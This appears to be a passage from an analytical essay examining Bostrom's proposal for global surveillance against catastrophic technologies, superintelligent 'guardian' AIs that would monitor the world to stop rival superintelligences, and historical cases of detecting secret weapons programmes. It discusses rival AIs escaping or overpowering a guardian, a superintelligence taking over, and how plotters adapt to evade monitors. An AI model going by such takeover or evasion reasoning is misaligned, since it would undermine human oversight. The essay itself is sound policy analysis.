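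A system that is ready before the discovery has a weakness that Bostrom does not discuss. Its software has to recognize the forbidden act before anyone knows what that act will be. If the engineers had never heard of a bomb made of glass and metal, the software would probably miss someone assembling one. They could update it once they learned of the bomb, perhaps within hours, but anyone who had already finished would have escaped notice. The officers would also need to know what to look for, so thousands of people would learn roughly how the weapon works.

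Bostrom thinks societies could also drift into a panopticon without deciding to build one, because monitoring is convenient for advertisers, users of consumer apps, people trying to prevent child abuse and regimes that want to suppress opposition. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that the technology for industrial-scale observation already exists and is widely used. But much of what companies and governments collect today concerns phones, purchases and online accounts, and such records could show that someone bought a battery without showing what he did with it in his kitchen.

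The other route is a shock such as the loss of several cities, after which Bostrom expects strong public support for extreme measures. A government without universal monitoring might lock up anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 percent chance of planning to destroy a city. He suggests the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. As a milder alternative, the government could require only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear tags. This would be far less intrusive than tagging everyone, but would do nothing about plotters not on the list.

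### Would it catch enough people?

If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people each planned one attack in the coming year, surveillance software that detected 99 percent of the plots would miss 80. If it also raised one false alarm per 100,000 person-days, an average person would set one off about every 270 years, but the whole population would set off 80,000 a day.

The officers could review that many alarms. If each takes 15 minutes, 80,000 alarms take 20,000 hours, or a day's work for 2,500 officers on eight-hour shifts. Even if false alarms were a thousand times as common, 2.5 million officers, only about 0.03 percent of the world's people, could review them all.

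Boredom might be a bigger problem than workload. The 7,920 plotters whom the software detects would produce about 22 real alarms a day, against 80,000 false ones. An officer who reviewed 32 alarms per shift would see a real plotter about once in 115 shifts and spend the rest of the time dismissing innocent people. If officers wrongly dismissed 5 percent of the real alarms, they would miss 396 plotters, about five times the 80 that the software misses, and a total of 476 would get through.

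Suppose that each successful attack kills a million people. Without the system, 8,000 such attacks would be enough to kill everyone alive. With it, the 80 plotters whom the software misses would kill 80 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. That is 1 percent of humanity, far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent. The officers' mistakes would raise the toll to 476 million, or about 6 percent, still below the threshold. Even a system that caught only 86 percent of plotters would keep deaths just under 15 percent, although the ruin of so many cities might still meet his other test, a lasting collapse in world output.

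If one attacker can end civilization, a system that misses 80 of 8,000 plotters is inadequate. To have even a 50 percent chance of stopping all 8,000, it could miss no more than about one plotter in 11,500. For a 99 percent chance, it could miss only about one in 800,000. Any system that relies on tired officers and police response times seems very unlikely to achieve such rates.

The system looks better if few plotters have the skill to succeed. In the previous section's example, eight capable people together had about a 57 percent chance of causing a pandemic that kills billions. A system that stopped 99 percent of attempts would cut that to 0.8 percent. But if eight new people tried every year, the chance of at least one success within a century would still be about 55 percent.

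These calculations also assume that plotters do not adapt. In practice they would look for ways to keep their hands out of view, or divide the work into steps that each look innocent. Anyone who found a working method could tell others. A detection rate measured on ordinary criminals could overstate the chance of catching plotters who had spent years studying the system.

Bostrom's claims are broadly consistent with these numbers. He says that full use of existing technology could plausibly deal with "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities, so some might remain. For a pandemic weapon that a single person could use, he demands "virtually perfect reliability". He argues by elimination, rejecting the other measures because each fails in some cases, but the panopticon would too.

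### Officers who want destruction

Some of the people who run the system could belong to the apocalyptic residual. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, a staff of 2.5 million would include two or three such people by chance. The true number could be higher, because someone planning an attack would have good reason to apply.

A malicious officer could dismiss an alarm about an accomplice only if that officer received it. If the software assigned each alarm at random to one of 2,500 officers, the chance of that would be one in 2,500, and a second reviewer would make a wrongful dismissal even less likely. Engineers are a greater danger, because someone who could change the software might make it ignore a particular person, and no officer would see an alarm.

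Bostrom's main answer is that software and human supervisors would watch the officers closely. This moves the problem to the supervisors, but a plot would be much less likely to succeed if it required several insiders to cooperate. In a note, he also suggests replacing some of the officers with the public. The system would send an anonymous feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would receive the full version if at least ten of them voted to investigate. A few malicious people could not suppress a real alarm, because more than 90 of the 100 would have to vote against investigating it.

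With about 80,000 alarms a day, an average person would have to judge one roughly every 1,000 days, which seems bearable. But juries would also spread knowledge. Nearly 800,000 citizens a year would watch a real plotter at work, and on Bostrom's figure about one of them would probably belong to the apocalyptic residual. The danger depends on how much a viewer could learn from the video.

### States that refuse

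Even a perfect system would leave a gap if some countries did not use it. A country with 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany, contains 1 percent of humanity and so about 80 of the 8,000 plotters. If it refused to join, it would shelter as many plotters as the software misses in the whole world, and plotters elsewhere would have an obvious reason to move there.

Bostrom considers a state that refuses to adopt mass surveillance because it values personal freedom too highly or because its constitution guarantees privacy. He thinks even one refusal would be unacceptable if a single malicious act could cause a pandemic that killed billions. He compares such a state, even if it is otherwise admirably governed, to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven.

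Bostrom's remedy is global governance strong enough to compel every state to take part. This would not require a world government. He writes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in a dire emergency would in theory be sufficient. He doesn't explain how anyone would compel a nuclear-armed state, and an attempt might start the kind of war he wants to prevent. Other countries could instead close their borders, which might keep out a person with a bulky bomb but probably not a pandemic.

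A state that ran the tags within its own borders could also exempt its weapons scientists, and other states would learn nothing about their work unless they too had access to the recordings.

### Proposal or illustration?

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom was recommending any of this. The press report *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* called his ideas "a chilling set of proposals". Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* referred to "Bostrom's plan" as if it were meant to cure everything. When a reader objected, Tabarrok conceded in the comments that he had been "a little sloppy" and said he had noted elsewhere that Bostrom's case was only pro tanto. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, assessed worldwide real-time surveillance as a policy and concluded that it is not currently a good idea.

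Bostrom's notes support those who read the high-tech panopticon as an illustration. He writes that the details are "for illustration only" and that special glasses could do the same job as a necklace. He also chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers of the full range of ways people could use such a system.

On the other hand, Bostrom calculates what the system would cost, describes how it could win political support and explains why it may have to exist before the danger does. Some readers understandably took this for advocacy. The fairest reading is that the tag is an illustration, but that he is serious about the case, which could be outweighed, for building the capacity behind it.

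## Why a guardian would need to see nearly everything

Bostrom's case for universal monitoring centres on people who want to cause mass destruction. A guardian would also have to prevent rival superintelligences, whose builders may want only money, prestige or national security. The argument that it would have to watch nearly everything has five steps:

1. A single rival superintelligence or engineered pandemic may be enough to cause a catastrophe.
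2. People can finish such a project out of sight.
3. Once they have finished, it may be too late to stop the result.
4. Nothing short of near-total monitoring would find every such project in time.
5. A guardian therefore needs near-total monitoring.

Step 4 depends on what signs hidden projects leave, which has to be judged from historical and technical evidence. The first three steps depend more on who could build a rival and how strong the guardian already is.

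### What the AI Nanny and the Sysop would watch

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagines an AI Nanny as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to "powerful worldwide surveillance systems, online and in the physical world", control a great many robots, and have links to self-driving cars, robot factories and the automation systems in homes and other buildings. Goertzel lists the robots and links as ways for the Nanny to act, but household robots and cars also carry cameras and microphones, so they would let it see into most homes.

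The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. If most people came to oppose universal surveillance, this inhibition would conflict with its duty to block threatening technologies. Goertzel does not explain which would prevail.

Goertzel answers the objection that the Nanny might fail to recognize a technology smarter than itself by comparing the Nanny to a highly intelligent person who supervises the creative projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison assumes that the supervisor can see the projects. A guardian might infer a hidden laboratory from a few odd purchases, and so need fewer observations than human police, but it would still need some.

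Yudkowsky's Sysop would see even more. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, it controls all the matter in the solar system. People could do anything with the matter they owned, but someone who tried, for example, to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Even if Earth became a refuge for people who wanted to live without advanced technology, Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence there, partly to stop anyone from creating an AI on a home computer to torment it. To do that, the Sysop would have to know what every home computer was running, whereas Bostrom's tags would record only what appeared on the screen.

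In the mailing-list message *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he did not propose to have the Sysop create the best of all possible worlds, so it would not have to forecast the whole course of society. A limited purpose reduces what a guardian has to predict and how often it interferes, but it does much less to reduce what the guardian has to watch, because somebody could attempt a forbidden act almost anywhere.

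Anders Sandberg (2001) argued in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* that such a system would have to process about as much information as the rest of society, so society would either have to stop growing or end up spending most of its resources on monitoring itself. Brian Atkins (2001), of the institute that published Yudkowsky's study, replied in the same thread that the Sysop need only be as intelligent as the most complex being it oversaw. It could store a "recipe" for each thing it had already evaluated and send copies of itself wherever needed.

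This answers the worry about intelligence better than the worry about capacity, since all those copies would need computers to run on. How much computing power the guardian needs depends on how much easier it is to check a computation than to perform it. If checking takes 1 percent of the effort, the guardian needs about 1 percent as much computing power as everyone else combined. If it has to rerun everything, it needs as much as they have. Atkins suggested that the Sysop could simulate whatever it ran into, which would take a lot of computing power in a society that kept inventing new things.

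Yudkowsky had presented the Sysop as his guess about what a friendly superintelligence would choose to become, and he did not want programmers to build it in as a requirement. By August 2001, according to Atkins, the institute had removed nearly all mention of it from its website. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, Yudkowsky eventually told the list to "consider the Sysop Scenario junked", although the problem that had led him to it remained.

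### Is one project enough?

For an engineered pandemic, the claim that one project is enough rests on Bostrom's scenario in which a single release of a pathogen kills billions. No pandemic has killed a billion people, so the scenario is a forecast about what biotechnology will make possible.

A rival superintelligence is by definition able to defeat or escape the guardian, so one is enough to end the guardian's protection. A single rival might be benevolent, but Yudkowsky argued that if many groups each build a superintelligence, one will eventually be an aggressor, though most may turn out well and a few may cut themselves off from everybody else. He compared this to going through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. If each new superintelligence has an independent 5 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

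An aggressor is less of a threat if the other 19 can contain it. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew whether attack or defence would have the advantage at the limits of technology. But he thought that perfect defences would let somebody create trillions of minds and torture them without anyone being able to break in. To prevent this, a guardian would have to intervene before the defences were built. Strong defences would still make a single rival much less dangerous to everyone outside them.

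Sandberg doubted that any technology would be instantly and thoroughly devastating. He expected disasters to happen and countermeasures to follow. Atkins replied that he would not like even a relatively small catastrophe that killed 100,000 people. Preventing catastrophes of that size is a much higher standard than preventing the end of civilization. A guardian that had to stop every project capable of killing 100,000 people would have far more to look for than one that had to stop only those capable of killing a billion.

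Step 1 claims only that one project *may* be enough, which is hard to deny. It is still unclear how likely this is, and the likelihood affects how much monitoring people should accept.

### From governments to basements

Whether people can finish a project in secret depends on the resources it requires. As long as a superintelligence requires an enormous data centre, only governments and large companies can build a superintelligence. Bostrom treats a race between such developers as a Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks.

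Domestic surveillance does not solve this problem, because a government could watch every one of its citizens and still build a superintelligence itself. To check what it is doing, other governments need access to its data centres and laboratories, not its citizens' homes. Bostrom worries about how better surveillance would affect conflict between states, but allows that it might help indirectly by making arms treaties easier to verify. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky did not expect mutually assured destruction to keep the peace between superintelligences.

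The problem changes as the necessary resources shrink. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* predicted that growing computing power would bring AI within reach of nations that ignored a ban, then of factions, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually somebody might create it by accident. In the earlier example, better algorithms cut the requirement 500-fold, from a hundred thousand chips to 200. This would take about nine years if the requirement halved every year, or about four and a half if it halved every six months. By then the danger would look much more like Type 1.

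Hardly anybody would use an "easy nuke" to blow up a city for money, but plenty of people might build a superintelligence because they expected it to be safe and to make them rich. The number willing to try could therefore be far larger than Bostrom's one person in a million. But people who want to be rich usually also want to stay out of prison, so a good chance of getting caught would deter many of them, though not the apocalyptic residual. A guardian might therefore not need perfect detection against ambitious builders, even if there are more of them.

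Even inspectors who knew about every chip in a building might be unable to tell whether the AI inside was dangerous. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly AI and also let a court verify compliance. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which would only make bad programmers write code that looked modular. A guardian that permitted safe superintelligences and banned dangerous ones would therefore have to inspect each design in great depth. Banning all superintelligences would be easier, because the guardian would only need to recognize how capable a system was.

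### How a lead buys time

Nobody can recall a pathogen after releasing it, but a finished one can sit in a freezer for years, which may give police time to find it. A superintelligence could leave less time. Yudkowsky's study includes a simple alarm for AI systems that improve themselves. If a system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, the alarm should page the programmers and shut the system down once it has made 50,000 within 24 hours. He wanted the software to check the count after every improvement instead of every hour, because "a lot can happen in an hour". If he was right about the speed, monthly inspections would be useless in the final stage.

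But "too late" also depends on how far ahead the guardian is. Suppose that the guardian and a latecomer improve along the same path, each doubling in capability every three months. (These numbers are only illustrative, because there is no agreed measure of capability.) A guardian that started two years earlier is eight doublings ahead, or 256 times as capable, while one that started three months earlier is only twice as capable. In general, a lead of *L* with a doubling time of *d* puts the guardian ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*, so the same lead gives a larger advantage when AI improves faster.

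Some writers think even a modest lead could be decisive. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* points to the Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but faced opponents whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It predicts that superintelligence will bring decades of military progress in a short time. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate even if AI improved gradually. He called this at best one argument among many.

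RAND contrasts the view that a leader in advanced AI could make its position permanent with an economic view that rivals would invest and imitate until the early advantage disappeared. If the economic view is right, the guardian's lead would give it more time, but it would still need to find rivals. The formula above also fails if a latecomer steals the guardian's designs, or if the guardian reaches a limit and the latecomer catches up.

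Goertzel's Nanny would be especially vulnerable to this. He wanted it to have a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence, so that it would stay predictable. If its capability stayed fixed, a rival that began with 1/256 of that capability and doubled every three months would catch up in two years. The Nanny would still have its robots and factories, but the limit that makes it safer for the people it protects would also make it depend far more on early detection, and so on surveillance, than a Sysop that kept improving.

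A guardian with a big enough lead could still stop a rival after it was finished, which would give monitoring more time to find it. Suppose that a hidden project takes two years and that monitoring has a 10 percent chance of exposing it in any given month. The guardian then has a 92 percent chance of finding it before it is finished. If the guardian could still shut the rival down for two years after that, the chance of finding the rival in time rises to 99.4 percent. With 20 such projects, the extra two years raise the chance of finding all of them in time from 19 percent to 88 percent. The higher figures assume that a finished rival hides no better than its builders did. It might hide much better, or it might give itself away as soon as it tried to do anything large.

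Bostrom suggests that, similarly, a world authority that had disarmed every state could keep a nuclear arsenal as a buffer against anyone who tried to rearm in secret. Inspectors would then not have to catch the first bomb, because one bomb would not defeat the authority. But one bomb could still destroy a city, and a superintelligence that was losing to the guardian might release a pandemic before it was defeated. The guardian's lead therefore has to be large enough for it to win before the rival can do great damage.

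### How reliable detection would have to be

If a guardian has an independent 99 percent chance of finding each of 20 hidden projects in time, its chance of finding all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. To raise that to 99 percent, it would need about a 99.95 percent chance of finding each one, which means missing no more than one in 2,000. The required miss rate is roughly the accepted risk of missing any project divided by the number of projects.

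| Hidden projects | Chance of finding all, at 99% each | Detection rate needed for a 99% chance of finding all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 82% | 99.95% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.99% |
| 400 | 2% | 99.9975% |

The last row is relevant to Goertzel's proposal, in which the Nanny would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. If people started two hidden projects a year, the Nanny could face 400 in that time.

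These figures are severe partly because every missed project counts as a catastrophe. If only one missed project in ten would succeed and do terrible harm, a detection rate of 99.5 percent would keep the risk from 20 projects to 1 percent. Deterrence also helps. If fear of getting caught stopped 15 of the 20 groups from starting, a guardian with a 99 percent chance of finding each remaining project would have about a 95 percent chance of finding all five.

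The result also depends on the assumption that each project is detected independently. Suppose instead that the guardian either finds all 20 projects or, because of one shared blind spot, misses all 20. A 99 percent detection rate then gives a 99 percent chance of finding them all, but a 1 percent chance that all 20 escape at once. Real detections would probably be partly correlated, since builders copy one another's tricks.

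A guardian with a required detection rate of 99.95 percent might need to watch much less than 99.95 percent of the world, or more. If every dangerous project needed a rare kind of chip, a guardian might reach that rate by tracking only those chips, without recording a single conversation. If a project needed only a laptop and a kitchen, a guardian that watched 99.95 percent of all kitchens might still fail, because the builders would look for an unwatched one. The arithmetic shows that detection would have to be extremely reliable, but it does not establish step 4's claim that only near-total monitoring could be that reliable.

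### Who watches before the guardian exists?

A superintelligent guardian can prevent rivals only if it is built before they are. Until then, humans have to find and stop hidden projects without its help, or somebody else may finish first. The argument therefore looks circular, because people who can find those projects may not need a guardian.

Goertzel wants a Nanny partly because he expects humans to become less and less able to monitor the world's technology. This makes the difficulty worse, because only humans can do the monitoring until somebody switches the Nanny on. A reader of his article called the race "a real coin toss" and expected several human-level AIs to appear at about the same time, some of them warlike. In another message in the Earthweb thread, Yudkowsky (2000) considered a proposal for a worldwide network of people, guided by markets and reputations, to direct the software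 that controls advanced nanotechnology. He objected that if the software was not superintelligent, somebody would write a superintelligence and it would take over.

The problem is not completely circular, because a project can come first without seeing its competitors. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and they won that race without watching every German laboratory. Yudkowsky wanted to "win as fast as possible, as simply as possible". But a developer that cannot see its rivals has to guess how close they are, and may launch an unsafe system out of fear of a competitor that is years behind or does not exist. Some monitoring beforehand would therefore help even a project that expected to win, by showing how much time it had for safety work.

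That early monitoring could be much narrower than the guardian's. While only a few organizations have the resources to build a superintelligence, inspectors could concentrate on them. If this works, step 4 is false for the time being, and near-total monitoring becomes necessary only later, when small groups can build a rival. A guardian might be running by then and could do the monitoring itself. If it becomes possible to build a superintelligence in a basement before anyone has built a trustworthy guardian, people would have to run something like Bostrom's panopticon without its help, or accept the risk that someone unknown to them builds a superintelligence first.

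## What gives away secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes

Past cases partly test the claim that only near-total monitoring could find every hidden project in time. Iraq, Syria, the Soviet Union and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo all worked in secret on weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders eventually found out about all four, though in the Iraqi and Soviet cases this took a decade or more.

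### Four properties of a footprint

A project's footprint is the set of traces that outsiders could observe, such as materials, buildings, power use, purchases, people and publications. Missing publications can also be a trace. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he guessed that the research had become secret.

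The usefulness of a trace depends partly on how visible it is. For example, a satellite can photograph a reactor building but not the contents of a laboratory freezer.

A trace's usefulness also depends on how well it separates forbidden work from lawful work. In an invented example, a country has 10,000 large industrial buildings, one of which is a secret uranium plant that uses an unusual amount of electricity. If 1 percent of ordinary factories use as much, analysts who search for high power use will have about 101 suspects. If only one ordinary factory in 10,000 does, they will have about two.

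Timing matters as well, because a trace that appears only when the weapon is ready leaves nobody time to stop it.

Finally, the more people who must know about a project, the more who might talk, defect or be careless with a computer. If each insider had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the project each year, a project with 7,000 insiders would have about a 50 percent chance of exposure within ten years. With 20 insiders, the chance would be 0.2 percent.

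### Iraq before 1991

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Baute (2004), who directed the agency's Iraq office, wrote in *Timeline Iraq* that the programme went undetected for a decade. Davis and Kay (1992) estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and was worth perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion. They thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

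IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but they saw only the facilities that Iraq had declared, which took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Iraq carried out secret work in other buildings there.

Outsiders also misread what they could see. American analysts expected Iraq to enrich uranium with centrifuges. They had discounted calutrons, which separate isotopes with large magnets, because the United States had found them slow and inefficient in the 1940s, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). Iraq was pursuing both methods. Reuters' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) reported that the allies never bombed Furat, a site for making centrifuges, during the Gulf War because they took it for a general industrial plant.

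After Iraq lost the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found mostly wreckage. But at a site called Tarmiya, the inspectors noticed equipment for a huge electrical load, which did not fit Iraq's explanation that the site made transformers. Around this time, an Iraqi engineer defected and described a large stock of electromagnetic enrichment machines. Veterans of the American calutron programme then studied the photographs from Tarmiya, and its purpose became much clearer.

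Reconnaissance photographs had meanwhile shown Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets. The second team tracked them to a military camp, where guards refused to let the inspectors in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment work and admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium.

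In September a tip from another defector led inspectors to the room in Baghdad that held the programme's documents. Iraqi authorities kept the team in the car park for three days and nights because it would not give the papers back.

Routine inspections had missed the programme for ten years. Inspectors with much wider access exposed its core in about eight weeks, but defectors, spy photographs and the threat of further sanctions against a defeated government also helped.

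### Syria's reactor

Syria began building a reactor near the Euphrates in about 2001, with North Korean help. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how slowly American officials pieced together the evidence. In 2001 they had information about contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear organizations. By 2003 they thought the contacts probably involved nuclear work, and by 2005 they knew roughly which region to search. Satellite images of the region showed a large building, but its exterior didn't reveal its purpose.

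In spring 2007 the Americans obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of which showed a reactor under construction inside the building. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls with the satellite images to make sure it was the same building. TWZ's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor* cites a report in The New Yorker that Israeli agents had copied the photographs from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, who had taken it to Vienna for an IAEA meeting.

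Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007. Its military intelligence had by then monitored the project for two years, according to WGBH's *Israel Acknowledges Having Bombed A Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor In 2007* (2018). The Americans believed the reactor could have started at any time, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing. Intelligence agencies therefore found it only just in time.

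The IAEA did less well, because other governments gave it their information only after the bombing. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the agency regretted both this delay and the use of force before inspectors could establish the facts. Syria had cleared the site by the time inspectors arrived in 2008, but they still found uranium particles there. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.

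Syria's fuel stayed hidden far longer. In July 2026 the government that had replaced Bashar al-Assad's told the IAEA about another site, where inspectors found around 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, according to Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Murphy's *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that most of it was reactor fuel. The agency's head told reporters that inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach it, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). Stored metal needs no cooling system, and there is very little for a satellite to photograph. Inspectors had suspected for years that Syria had undeclared uranium, but they found it only after the government changed.

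### How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards start with bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the books of each plant against their own measurements. The basic sum is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the amount of nuclear material a plant should have and the amount measured should be close to zero, but no measurement is exact. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the overall measurement error is 1 percent, the difference is uncertain by 10 kilograms, more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can show whether anyone has moved material between their visits.

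Checking a state's records cannot uncover material that the state never declared. Before 1991 the IAEA had the legal authority to look for such material, but in practice it mostly checked what states had reported. This approach failed badly in Iraq. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Baute believed that inspectors with such authority would have prevented most of Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha.

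Inspectors in Iraq also found a way to test a bombed facility where they could not take conventional samples. They wiped objects with cotton towels, and laboratories found traces of uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. The IAEA now takes such swipes routinely, and according to its *Swipe Check*, its laboratory can identify uranium and plutonium at weights below a trillionth of a gram. These traces distinguish forbidden from lawful work very well, since a food factory, for example, has no reason to contain highly enriched uranium. However, they are almost impossible to detect until someone enters the right building and takes a swipe.

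The IAEA can conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in a state once an Additional Protocol is in force there and the agency has finished a broader evaluation. For 2025 it drew this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). An unfinished evaluation means that the agency cannot yet give this assurance, not that it is accusing the state of anything.

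Nuclear inspections depend heavily on the cooperation of the country being inspected. The European Union noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared, because Iran was not cooperating. Refusing access alerts other governments but does not show them where the uranium is.

### Detecting nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a store of uranium. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its organization runs most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Seismometers record vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound sensors detect sound in the air too low for people to hear. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

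Analysts locate an event by comparing when its seismic waves reached different stations. They can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by the mixture of waves it produces, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake happens when rock slips along a fault. Radioactive gas detected later can confirm that the explosion was nuclear.

The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. It did so without recording anybody's conversations or sending anyone into the country. But this kind of evidence comes late, because North Korea had already made the plutonium and built a device before the 2006 test.

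### How much detection is enough?

In 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete nuclear test ban, seismic instruments could not yet reliably tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

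Suppose the Soviet Union had 100 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have a 3 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 7 percent chance. If ten of the tremors were secret tests, three inspections would have about a 27 percent chance of finding at least one and seven would have about a 53 percent chance.

A seismologist could calculate these figures but could not say which is good enough, because that depends on how much harm a secret test would do, how much the Soviet Union would fear exposure and what the alternative to a treaty is. A 27 percent chance of public disgrace might deter a government that had little to gain from cheating but might not deter one that expected a decisive advantage.

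Better instruments can reduce the need for inspections. If seismologists could identify 90 of the 100 tremors as earthquakes, three inspections would have a 30 percent chance of finding a single test among the remaining ten. The United States could then have accepted the Soviet number of three and still had a much better chance of catching that test than with seven inspections among all 100 tremors.

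More inspections would also have created more opportunities for espionage. Daley cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can also reveal the other side's weaknesses to exploit in a war. Cryptographic methods for checking warheads are one attempt to avoid this problem.

Inspections cannot remove all doubt. According to the IAEA's 2011 report on Syria, the agency has accepted since its early years that absolute proof of compliance is impossible and that it has to draw reasonable inferences. A guardian would also have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, because no amount of monitoring would give it certainty.

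### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and, at about the same time, set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work was on weapons.

Western governments had a clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory belonged to the army but served the same weapons effort as Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. In 1994, 15 years after the outbreak, investigators published findings showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

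Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Biopreparat had by then existed for about 16 years. Its buildings were visible in satellite images, but a vaccine factory looks much like a weapons factory. Even when British and American experts toured several of the institutes in 1991, their hosts still insisted that the work was defensive.

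Iraq allows an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of weapon, because the Security Council's demands covered both at once. Inspectors exposed the main part of the nuclear programme within months. Iraq did not admit to producing biological weapons agents until July 1995, after inspectors found that it had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. It admitted more that August, when Hussein Kamel, who had supervised all its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, fled the country.

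Even afterwards, monitoring was difficult. A study by the think tank CSIS describes inspectors watching more than 300 sites in one medium-sized country, under exceptionally strict rules. The sites ranged from breweries and pesticide plants to microbiology laboratories. All of them could have made biological weapons, and each had its own monitoring plan.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, some of them trained scientists, but only a small group worked on its weapons. From 1990 the sect tried several times to make and spread biological agents. In 1993 members released anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, apparently harming nobody. Neighbours complained about the smell, but officials did not realize it was an attack, and the public found out only after police arrested the sect's leaders two years later.

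The sect's chemical weapons left more traces. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police at first suspected a local man whose family was among the victims. People living near the sect's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes, and soil from the area contained sarin residues, as a newspaper reported on 1 January 1995. Police were preparing a raid when the sect attacked the Tokyo underground on 20 March, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

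Bostrom's freedom tags might well have caught the sect, but a faster ordinary investigation might have too. Neighbours had noticed both projects, and a newspaper had reported the residues by early 1995. In the chemical case, the police had evidence and acted on it too slowly. The biological case is more worrying, because a bad smell could have had many innocent causes. If the anthrax had worked, the first clear evidence would have been people falling ill.

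### The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

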